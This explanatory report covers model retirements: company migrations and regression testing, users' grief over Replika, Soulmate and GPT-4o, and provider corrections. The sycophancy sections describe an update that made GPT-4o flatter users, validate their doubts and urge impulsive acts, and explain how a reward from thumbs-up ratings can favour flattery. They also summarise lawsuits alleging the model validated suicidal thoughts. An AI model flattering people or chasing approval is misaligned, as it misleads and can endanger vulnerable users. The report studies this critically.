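chance that a failed answer is correct = 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.625) = 13%

A model that earns ten more passes per 100 answers therefore has an estimated lead of only about six correct answers (10 × 0.58). Verint repeated this calculation with many plausible values for the judge's error rates to get a range for each model's lead over Claude 3 Haiku.

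Qwen3-32B gave an estimated 9.8 more correct answers per 100 than the old model on Verint's questions, with a 90% range from 4.2 to 16.2, and 6.4 more on HotpotQA, a public test. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite led the old model by almost 5 on both. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for requests that include files. Claude Haiku 4.5, the replacement that Anthropic recommends, gave the most correct answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in several of Verint's regions. Verint's rule was to drop models that were measurably worse than the old one, but it also dropped two that were not clearly better. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that Verint may have eliminated some models unnecessarily because the test sets were small, with 51 of Verint's own questions and 200 from HotpotQA.

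Verint also tried to improve the old prompt for Nova 2 Lite. It put key instructions in capitals, as Amazon advises, used Amazon's automatic rewriting tool, and ran a program that searches for better prompts. None gave a clear gain on both tests. Amazon's tool seemed to help on Verint's questions but lowered the estimate for HotpotQA by 3.3 correct answers per 100. The search program's prompt gained 8 on Verint's questions, partly by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but nothing on HotpotQA. Capitals raised both estimates slightly, but the gains could be chance. With so few questions, Verint could have missed a modest improvement.

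### Rewriting prompts at Tursio

Tursio, which makes a search tool for company databases, wrote its prompts for GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompts passed all the company's tests on that model. When OpenAI retired it, the same prompts passed 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio had moved to GPT-4.5-preview first, but OpenAI soon announced that it would retire that model too, with three months' notice.

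The newer models no longer filled in what Tursio's short prompts left out. When asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 omitted the instruction to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software couldn't process. OpenAI warned in its guide that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers less. Tursio therefore spelled out its rules on format, column names and missing information, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 passed every test with the new prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Tursio kept revising the prompts until the tests passed.

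The company also collected 110 questions of varying difficulty, based on what customers had asked, to test each new model. Tripathi and colleagues state that the first migration took a couple of months and that this procedure reduces the work to a couple of weeks. Some of the time saved may come from the staff's experience with the first migration.

Verint may have needed less rewriting because it could choose among eleven models and keep those that worked well with its existing prompt. Tursio stayed with OpenAI and had to adapt the prompt to the model. Its old prompts also left more requirements unstated, and Yang and colleagues found that performance on unstated requirements is the most likely to drop when the model changes.

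### Regression tests

Both companies relied on their own tests, but most developers in Kim's sample just changed the model's name. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at particular tasks, which is a strong reason to test tasks individually. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, but 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the math problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks became reliably worse. When they shuffled the answers between the two versions, their method almost never found a change. They chose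 tests on which the models' answers varied, so customers with easier tasks should see fewer losses.

Because a model's answers vary by chance, each test needs several trials. If a new model reads an invoice correctly 70% of the time, one trial has a 70% chance of missing the problem, while five trials have only a 17% chance of missing it. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open-weight models in which a single trial missed 42% of the reliable changes.

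A test also has to be as strict as the program that uses the answers. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under scoring that tolerated small differences in format.

Customers who use an AI model to grade the answers also have to deal with changes to that model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompts for grading how relevant passages were to a search. With one prompt, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 mini. With a more elaborate prompt, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A customer who replaces the judge and the tested model together can't tell which of them caused a change in scores. Keeping the old judge works only until its provider withdraws it, as Anthropic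 did in June 2026 when it retired Claude Sonnet 4, Verint's judge, from its own API. Verint has already graded answers by hand, so it can check a new judge against those.

### Gates, abstraction layers and warnings

Chishti and colleagues propose a compatibility gate, in which customers write down what a model must do, test each kind of risk separately and block any new version that falls short. For a coding assistant, the rules might require that over 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured output has the right format and that no code fails a security check. Testing each risk separately prevents a good average from hiding a serious fault in one area. The evidence for this approach is thin, because they tried it by hand with only 25 prompts and chose the thresholds by intuition. A gate also can't keep a retired model running, so it helps most with optional upgrades, or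 with a forced one when the customer has time to test several replacements.

An abstraction layer is code between a program and one or more providers that lets developers change models in one place. Only 3% of the migrations in Kim's data were in code that already had one, and 70% of these were late, about the same as for other projects. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the data don't support this, since projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without one added 8. Larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, in which case little can be learned about its effect from this comparison.

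A gateway between an application and a model can hide a problem. OpenRouter ignores temperature and the other sampling settings that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An application that sets the temperature keeps running without an error message, but the setting no longer has any effect.

Some simpler precautions address the faults that Kim found. Developers can keep the model's name in a settings file, make failed requests visible instead of replacing them with a default answer, and check retirement dates automatically. Once OpenAI sets a shutdown date for a model, its API includes that date in the model's description, and Anthropic lets customers export a record of which models they use. An automatic check can alert whoever maintains the program, even when the provider's email goes to a contractor who opened the account and has since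 left. Kim believes that such a check would have prevented most of the late migrations, but did not test whether developers who see a warning act on it in time.

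## What happens to people attached to a model

Someone who talks to a model every evening for company can't replace it the way a developer can, by moving a program to another model and testing it until it works. A new model can match the old one on every test and still seem like a stranger. Most of the research on such losses covers three cases: Replika changed how its companions behaved, Soulmate closed, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it, and removed it again.

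### Replika removes erotic roleplay

In Replika, an app made by the company Luka, each user talks to a personal chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or mentor. In early 2023, paying subscribers could also do erotic roleplay with it. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data or face a fine, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Chatbots that used to return a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". On March 24, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version.

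De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts that users wrote in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023:

| | Before February 3 | From February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

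The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the reaction. Reddit moderators responded by posting links to suicide prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues describe the result as deteriorated mental health, which seems too strong given that their search for expressions such as "I feel alone" found only 63 posts. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds. They also read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad, of which 65 explicitly mentioned sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the user's Replika. Of another 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned such problems, and 32 of those attributed them to the changes to Replika. Some users were clearly in distress, but the automatic counts are too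 high.

Two surveys suggest how attached Replika users were to their companions. In the first, 101 users rated their relationships with people, brands and apps. On average they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only close family members scored higher. In the second, 120 users imagined that various things they cared about had ceased to exist, and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. A pet scored 75, their Replika 64 and a favorite brand 47. They expected to be about equally disappointed by the loss of their Replika and of a favorite app, so the mourning scores seem to reflect more than annoyance at losing a useful product. Both groups were volunteers from Replika's online communities, so they were probably more attached than the average user.

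### The idea of a changed identity

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that users mourned because the chatbot no longer seemed to be the same individual, although its name, face and app remained. They call this identity discontinuity. The idea builds on earlier psychological research, in which people judged whether someone was still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. If users judge chatbots in the same way, corrections to a model's values will be especially disruptive.

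To test the idea, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion would think and act as before, and others that it had lost interest in deep conversation and would reject their attempts to spend time together. Expected mourning averaged 8 points out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second. When the company also let users return to the old version, the average fell from 51 to 39 for the cold companion but rose from 8 to 16 for the unchanged one. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the option made users with an unchanged companion wonder whether the update had altered something they couldn't see.

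Improvements could cause mourning too. In a second experiment, 302 users imagined either no change, a companion that understood language better, or one that could talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Mourning averaged 14 points for no change, 21 for the companion with better language understanding, and 40 for the third companion. Participants agreed that the third companion was technically more capable than the old one, but they saw it as the most changed.

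Because participants were randomly assigned to scenarios, these experiments show that the imagined behavior affected their answers. They are weaker evidence that a sense of changed identity caused the mourning, because participants rated both on the same page, and someone who dislikes an update may give high ratings on every question. People can also misjudge how they would feel, or how long the feeling would last.

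### Soulmate closes

Replika's users could still open the app and talk to something with their companion's name. Users of Soulmate, another companion app, lost access altogether when it closed in 2023, about a week after the company announced the closure. The researcher Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around that time. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them experienced the closure as both a technological and an emotional event, and that many called it a death, which some meant literally.

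Banks sorted users' accounts of losing their companions into deletion, departure and death. Lai explains that people coped differently depending on what they believed their companion was. Those who saw it as an idea or a collection of data that could exist elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned it as gone for good.

Recreating a companion elsewhere is much like moving a developer's prompt to a new model. The user can transfer the name, backstory and saved conversations, but not the habits the old model learned in training. Do and colleagues found no export tool, refund or other practical help from Soulmate, so users had to save what they could within the week. The 58 accounts show how varied the reactions were, but can't show how common each was among Soulmate's users.

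### OpenAI removes GPT-4o twice

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that many people used for work, and ChatGPT stayed open after each removal. The main dates come from OpenAI's announcements and from Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which remains ChatGPT's default model for 451 days |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and most users lose access to the old model |
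| August 10, 2025 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says GPT-4o will return; paying users get it back |
| September 27, 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that it may switch models in the middle of sensitive or emotional conversations |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o is retired from ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose GPT-4o in their custom chatbots |

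OpenAI first removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman's admission that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before the second removal. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had more personality, that users could adjust those models' warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

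Users kept their old conversations, but newer models now answer in them, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-4o remained available through the API, but on February 17 OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that ChatGPT had used. Wu points out that the newest dated snapshot is from November 2024, so people who switched to the API could use only an older version. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to build a replacement by using GPT-4o through the API to train their own models.

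Some users felt that their companion was changing even while its model kept the same name. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22% of the discussions about models described a personality that drifted within a single version. OpenAI's router, a silent update or chance could explain such reports. Users can't tell these causes apart from personal impressions alone, which may be why the study describes chronic uncertainty.

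### What the protesters wrote

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About twice as many expressed attachment to the model as practical dependence on it, and nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment. For example, someone who had spent months learning to write with GPT-4o could miss it both as a tool and as a colleague.

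Many of these users thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai argues that these users had little choice but to protest, since they didn't believe their companions could move to another service.

Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model protested in terms of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not reliably more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a shared protest about rights.

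The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Most of the difference comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made claims about rights. The 41 posts that described the loss of choice explicitly but in milder terms made such claims no more often than the rest. The two measures also overlap, since a person who complains of being forced is close to claiming a right to choose. The study does show that some users objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to what they lost.

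Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
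| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest or social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Relationships were the most common reason, but most posts that gave a reason didn't mention them. Of the posts that made demands, 42% asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o, 46% asked it to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and only 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. Few posts discussed moving to another model, which fits Lai's account of users who saw no acceptable substitute.

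Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini and has so far published only a preliminary check of 200 of them. In that check, one person's labels for the main reasons agreed moderately well with the majority vote of five models. They differed enough that reasons with similar shares could easily change order.

Reactions also differed by language. In a sample of 150 X posts from August 8 and 9, 2025, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to define themselves more through relationships, while English speakers more often turned to protest, irony or humor. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but culture is only one possible cause. Japanese and English speakers may use X for different purposes, and the posts don't show how each group had used GPT-4o.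 Each post also went into a single category, so a joke that hid sadness might not have counted as attachment. Providers still have reason to consider reactions in languages other than English when they estimate how a change will affect users.

### How many people this affects

The percentages from these studies can't be applied to ChatGPT's users as a whole, because posts under a protest hashtag come from the most committed users. People who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to write "#keep4o". The average account in Wu's study posted almost ten times, and frequent posters count for more in every percentage. Lai adds that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. Some people who are attached to a chatbot may also be too private or too ashamed to mention it in public.

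OpenAI's figure of 0.1% covers a much broader population, but even 0.1% can be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI didn't say which total it used. If it meant the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025, that would be 700,000 people.

The 0.1% also doesn't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o or felt its loss, because OpenAI counted only those still using it daily at the end. That includes people who chose the model out of habit or for a particular task. It leaves out people who used it only now and then, and those who lost it in August 2025 and didn't pay to get it back. Others may have given up by January because the router kept moving their emotional conversations to a different model.

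### Expressed distress and measured harm

Do and colleagues compiled 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform altered or ended people's relationships with chatbots. Platforms made half of these changes for safety, legal or similar compliance reasons. For 19 of the events, the researchers analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate the daily share that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. To account for wider trends, they also tracked three unrelated communities, including one about movies.

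After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 20 posts in 1,000 had shown signs of suicidal thoughts before a change, about 22 would have afterward. The margin of error for suicidal thoughts is wide enough to include no increase.

The type of change made a larger difference. Some changes removed or restricted something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. Relative to their level before the change, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher after these changes than after others, and the odds of loneliness were 35% higher. The odds of loneliness were also 49% higher when the platform offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. That last difference shrank by almost 4% a day, fast enough to disappear in about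 ten days. These estimates are rough because they come from only 19 events, and the researchers mostly selected changes known to have upset users.

Do and colleagues stress that they measured what communities expressed in public, not the mental health of individuals. After Replika's change, the number of posts per day quadrupled. If unhappy users post more while contented ones stay silent, the share of distressed posts rises even when no one's health has changed. The software also learned to recognize suicidal language from a support forum for people considering suicide. A user who writes that a company has killed their companion may use some of the same words without being in danger.

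To measure clinical harm, researchers would have to assess the same people before a change and months after it, and compare them with similar people who kept their model. None of these studies did so. Do and colleagues stopped two weeks after each change and, as of September 2026, still listed longer studies as future work. Wu's posts end less than seven weeks after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. We therefore don't know how many of the people who grieved in public recovered within weeks, became ill, or ended up better off without the model. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects that healthy people may be fine, while some users could grieve as they would for a friend. Her expectation is reasonable, but no one has yet tested it on the people who lost GPT-4o. A provider could run such a test more easily than outside researchers, because it knows the retirement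 date in advance and can invite the model's users to take part.

### Warning, choice and the hope of a reversal

Some evidence suggests that the way a model is withdrawn affects how much it hurts users. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Gahui Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive conversation with an AI ended. The warning helped strongly attached people most. In the Reddit data, however, changes with adequate notice didn't cause a clearly smaller immediate reaction than changes without it. Soulmate's one week of notice counted as adequate, so we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of several months' notice.

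Letting people return to the old version seems to help, since it reduced how much participants expected to mourn in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyzed online communities of companion users, found that people who believed a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

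These findings are compatible because being able to restore a model is different from hoping the company will bring it back. Replika users who received the offer in March 2023 could restore their old companions that day. GPT-4o users had no such option after February 2026, but OpenAI had reversed the model's first removal within three days the previous August, so they had reason to think protest might work again. #keep4o posts peaked around the second removal and continued for weeks afterward. The first reversal gave paying users six more months with the model, but it may have made the final retirement harder to accept.

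## Correcting behavior that users like

Flattery is harder to correct than the bookkeeper's superfluous sentence, because some users enjoy the flattery itself. Nobody wanted the sentence for its own sake, so her provider only had to worry about what depended on it. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The users who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o weren't defending that update, but many of them loved the model's warmth, and the line between warmth and flattery isn't obvious.

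### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company unintentionally made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Since the model's launch in May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such updates, the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and memory, which carries information between conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

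OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A made-up example shows how adding a reward based on user ratings can make training favor flattery even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7. Half of users would give the honest answer a thumbs-up, and 80% would give one to the flattering answer. If training adds 5 times that share to each score, the honest answer gets 10.5 points and the flattering one gets 11.

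Most of OpenAI's checks before the release looked good. The model did well on stored test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. But some of the staff who try out each model by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company released the update despite its testers' impressions because the users in the A/B test had liked the model.

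OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees recalled a Slack channel the team had created to discuss the problem, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the article. Four employees said that users had been more likely to come back to HH every day.

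OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

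A rollback can only restore an earlier version, which may have the same fault in a milder form. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the March version OpenAI returned to also had problems with sycophancy. That month, OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the Times article. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but restored the model that had prompted those emails.

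OpenAI promised several changes afterward. It would treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also admitted that it had not announced the April update, because it had expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations, but three months later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning.

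### What approval can and can't show

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. OpenAI also measured which answers users preferred side by side and how much they used the model, but flattery can improve those figures too. Someone who returns every day may be getting good advice or becoming dependent, and a count of daily visits doesn't distinguish the two.

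Approval is good evidence of a response's quality when users can check the result themselves. A bookkeeper can compare an invoice with the total the model gives her, so her thumbs-up probably means the total is correct. A person who asks whether to leave a job can't check the answer for months, and may by then have forgotten which conversation led to the decision. Any rating they give before then mostly reflects how pleasant the answer was to read.

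Disapproval is more informative than approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped the company recognize its mistake within two days of the full release. People who disliked the flattery had an obvious reason to complain, but those it harmed might have enjoyed it. A provider can therefore treat a surge of complaints as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't take users' satisfaction as proof that a behavior is good for them.

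In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that turns out badly, since users can then lower their opinion of it. It would help less with dependence, because a person who has gradually come to rely on a flattering chatbot may still be satisfied with it after a year. To detect that harm, a provider has to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the model's advice was sound or whether its heaviest users have become more isolated.

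### Moving sensitive messages to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI tried a correction that left GPT-4o in place. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

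When testing began later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router chose a model for each message separately, so one reply might come from GPT-4o and the next from GPT-5. ChatGPT would tell users which model was in use if they asked.

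"Emotional topics" covers more than acute distress, and people who use a chatbot for company discuss such topics often. They could still choose GPT-4o, but they might be switched to another model in the conversations they had chosen it for. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that critics accused OpenAI of treating adults like children and making the service worse. Others objected that they had to ask which model was answering, which OpenAI could have easily fixed by displaying the model's name next to each reply.

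Even a fairly accurate router would switch many messages from people who are in no danger. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and that the router recognizes 90% of these but also switches 2% of all other messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly switch 90 and wrongly switch 1,998, so about 96% of the switched messages would come from people who weren't in acute distress. The same problem arises whenever a system searches for something rare. Users could therefore be right that the router rarely had a good reason to interrupt them, even if OpenAI is right that it reached most people who needed help.

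The router affects fewer conversations than retiring a model would, and OpenAI can adjust it or switch it off without retraining a model. Whether it makes people safer depends on the model it switches them to. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians. The update reduced unsafe replies by up to 80%, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. That is a large improvement in the model's replies, but it doesn't show how the people who received them fared afterward.

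### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many of the users who protested against GPT-4o's retirement described its successors as cold. In March 2026, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this complaint on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model of the GPT-5 generation. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each. Eight concerned mental health, such as grief, panic attacks or suicidal thoughts, and six concerned companionship, such as a lonely retiree's daily chats. The researchers sent the same messages to each model five times, which gave 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, four of which were:

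| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but somewhat more likely to give advice that they should have left to a professional. The three models had about the same overall score, which combined all six measures.

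The models differed more within individual conversations than on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 on the second and third messages, and the model missed the crisis in two of five runs. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversation with the lonely retiree, who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. But when a user asked for advice about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

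A reasoning model may not always be the safer choice. In a script where the user applies guilt and emotional pressure to get unsafe medical advice, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 5.84 for avoiding such advice, against GPT-4o's 7.58, and gave poor answers to several messages in a row. OpenAI's router used newer reasoning models, which may resist such pressure better.

The study's first author founded the company that makes the AI judge, and nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human clinicians. The statistical tests treat the 70 conversations with each model as independent, although they repeat only 14 scripts, so the differences are less certain than they appear. Real users would also have reacted to the model's replies instead of following a script.

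The study also didn't compare the models that most protesters had in mind. It used the API, so it may have tested an older version of GPT-4o than the one in ChatGPT. It used GPT-5-mini as the replacement, but OpenAI reported in January 2026 that most use had moved to GPT-5.2.

Even with the right models, the empathy score might have missed what users valued. All three models averaged almost 9 out of 10, which makes it hard to tell good replies from excellent ones. Validation also raises the score, so a flattering reply might do well, and none of the six measures was for sycophancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, and that people remember a few unusually moving ones. That is possible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following, though the researchers point out that fewer people used it for conversation.

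The study gives good reason to doubt that newer models are generally worse at responding to emotions, but it is weak evidence against the users' broader complaint that the replacement differed in ways they cared about. Its most useful finding for providers is that a new model can be better at one kind of safety and worse at another, so a provider that replaces a model for safety reasons has to measure both.

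### The lawsuits over deaths and delusions

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that GPT-4o made Raine psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It states in its court filing that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

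Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped file them, some plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide, and others survived delusions that led to involuntary commitment, damaged reputations or debt. California's courts have since combined many such cases into one proceeding in San Francisco. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the proceeding covered about two dozen suits in July 2026 and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

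The proceeding is at an early stage and could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. The families argue that the chatbot is defective because OpenAI designed it to favor emotional intimacy over safety.

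In a separate case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned overlap with cases in state courts, not whether the allegations are true. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Their complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

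If the allegations in these suits are true, the harm extends beyond one faulty update and one model, and neither the rollback nor the retirement of GPT-4o removed the danger. Raine died on April 11, 2025, almost two weeks before OpenAI began to release the sycophantic update. A 15-year-old in Lebanon died in April 2026, and his family's suit concerns conversations that turned to suicide in late March, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

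Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how many people GPT-4o harmed or helped overall, though courts can eventually decide whether ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths. Families sue after a catastrophe, while people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis have no reason to go to court. But many families may never learn what a relative discussed with a chatbot, or may not want to sue.

### The cost of waiting

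If a flaw seriously harms people, it goes on harming them for as long as the provider waits to correct it. The provider can compare this harm with the benefit of giving users time to prepare. Suppose the flaw seriously harms h people a month, and t months of notice would spare s people comparable harm from a sudden loss. Waiting does less harm than acting at once only if:

s > h × t

If a flaw harms 5 people a month and giving users three months' notice before correcting it would protect 10, waiting harms 15 people to protect 10. If the provider has a temporary measure that reduces the harm to 1 person a month, waiting harms only 3 people to protect the same 10. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt was such a measure, though it was needed for only a day or two.

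Nobody has reliable values for h and s for GPT-4o. The evidence on harm is mainly lawsuits, and the evidence on loss is mainly public posts. Neither can be used to estimate how many people suffered serious harm. This uncertainty favors temporary measures, which reduce the risk from the flaw while the provider finds out more, but it doesn't by itself favor either side.

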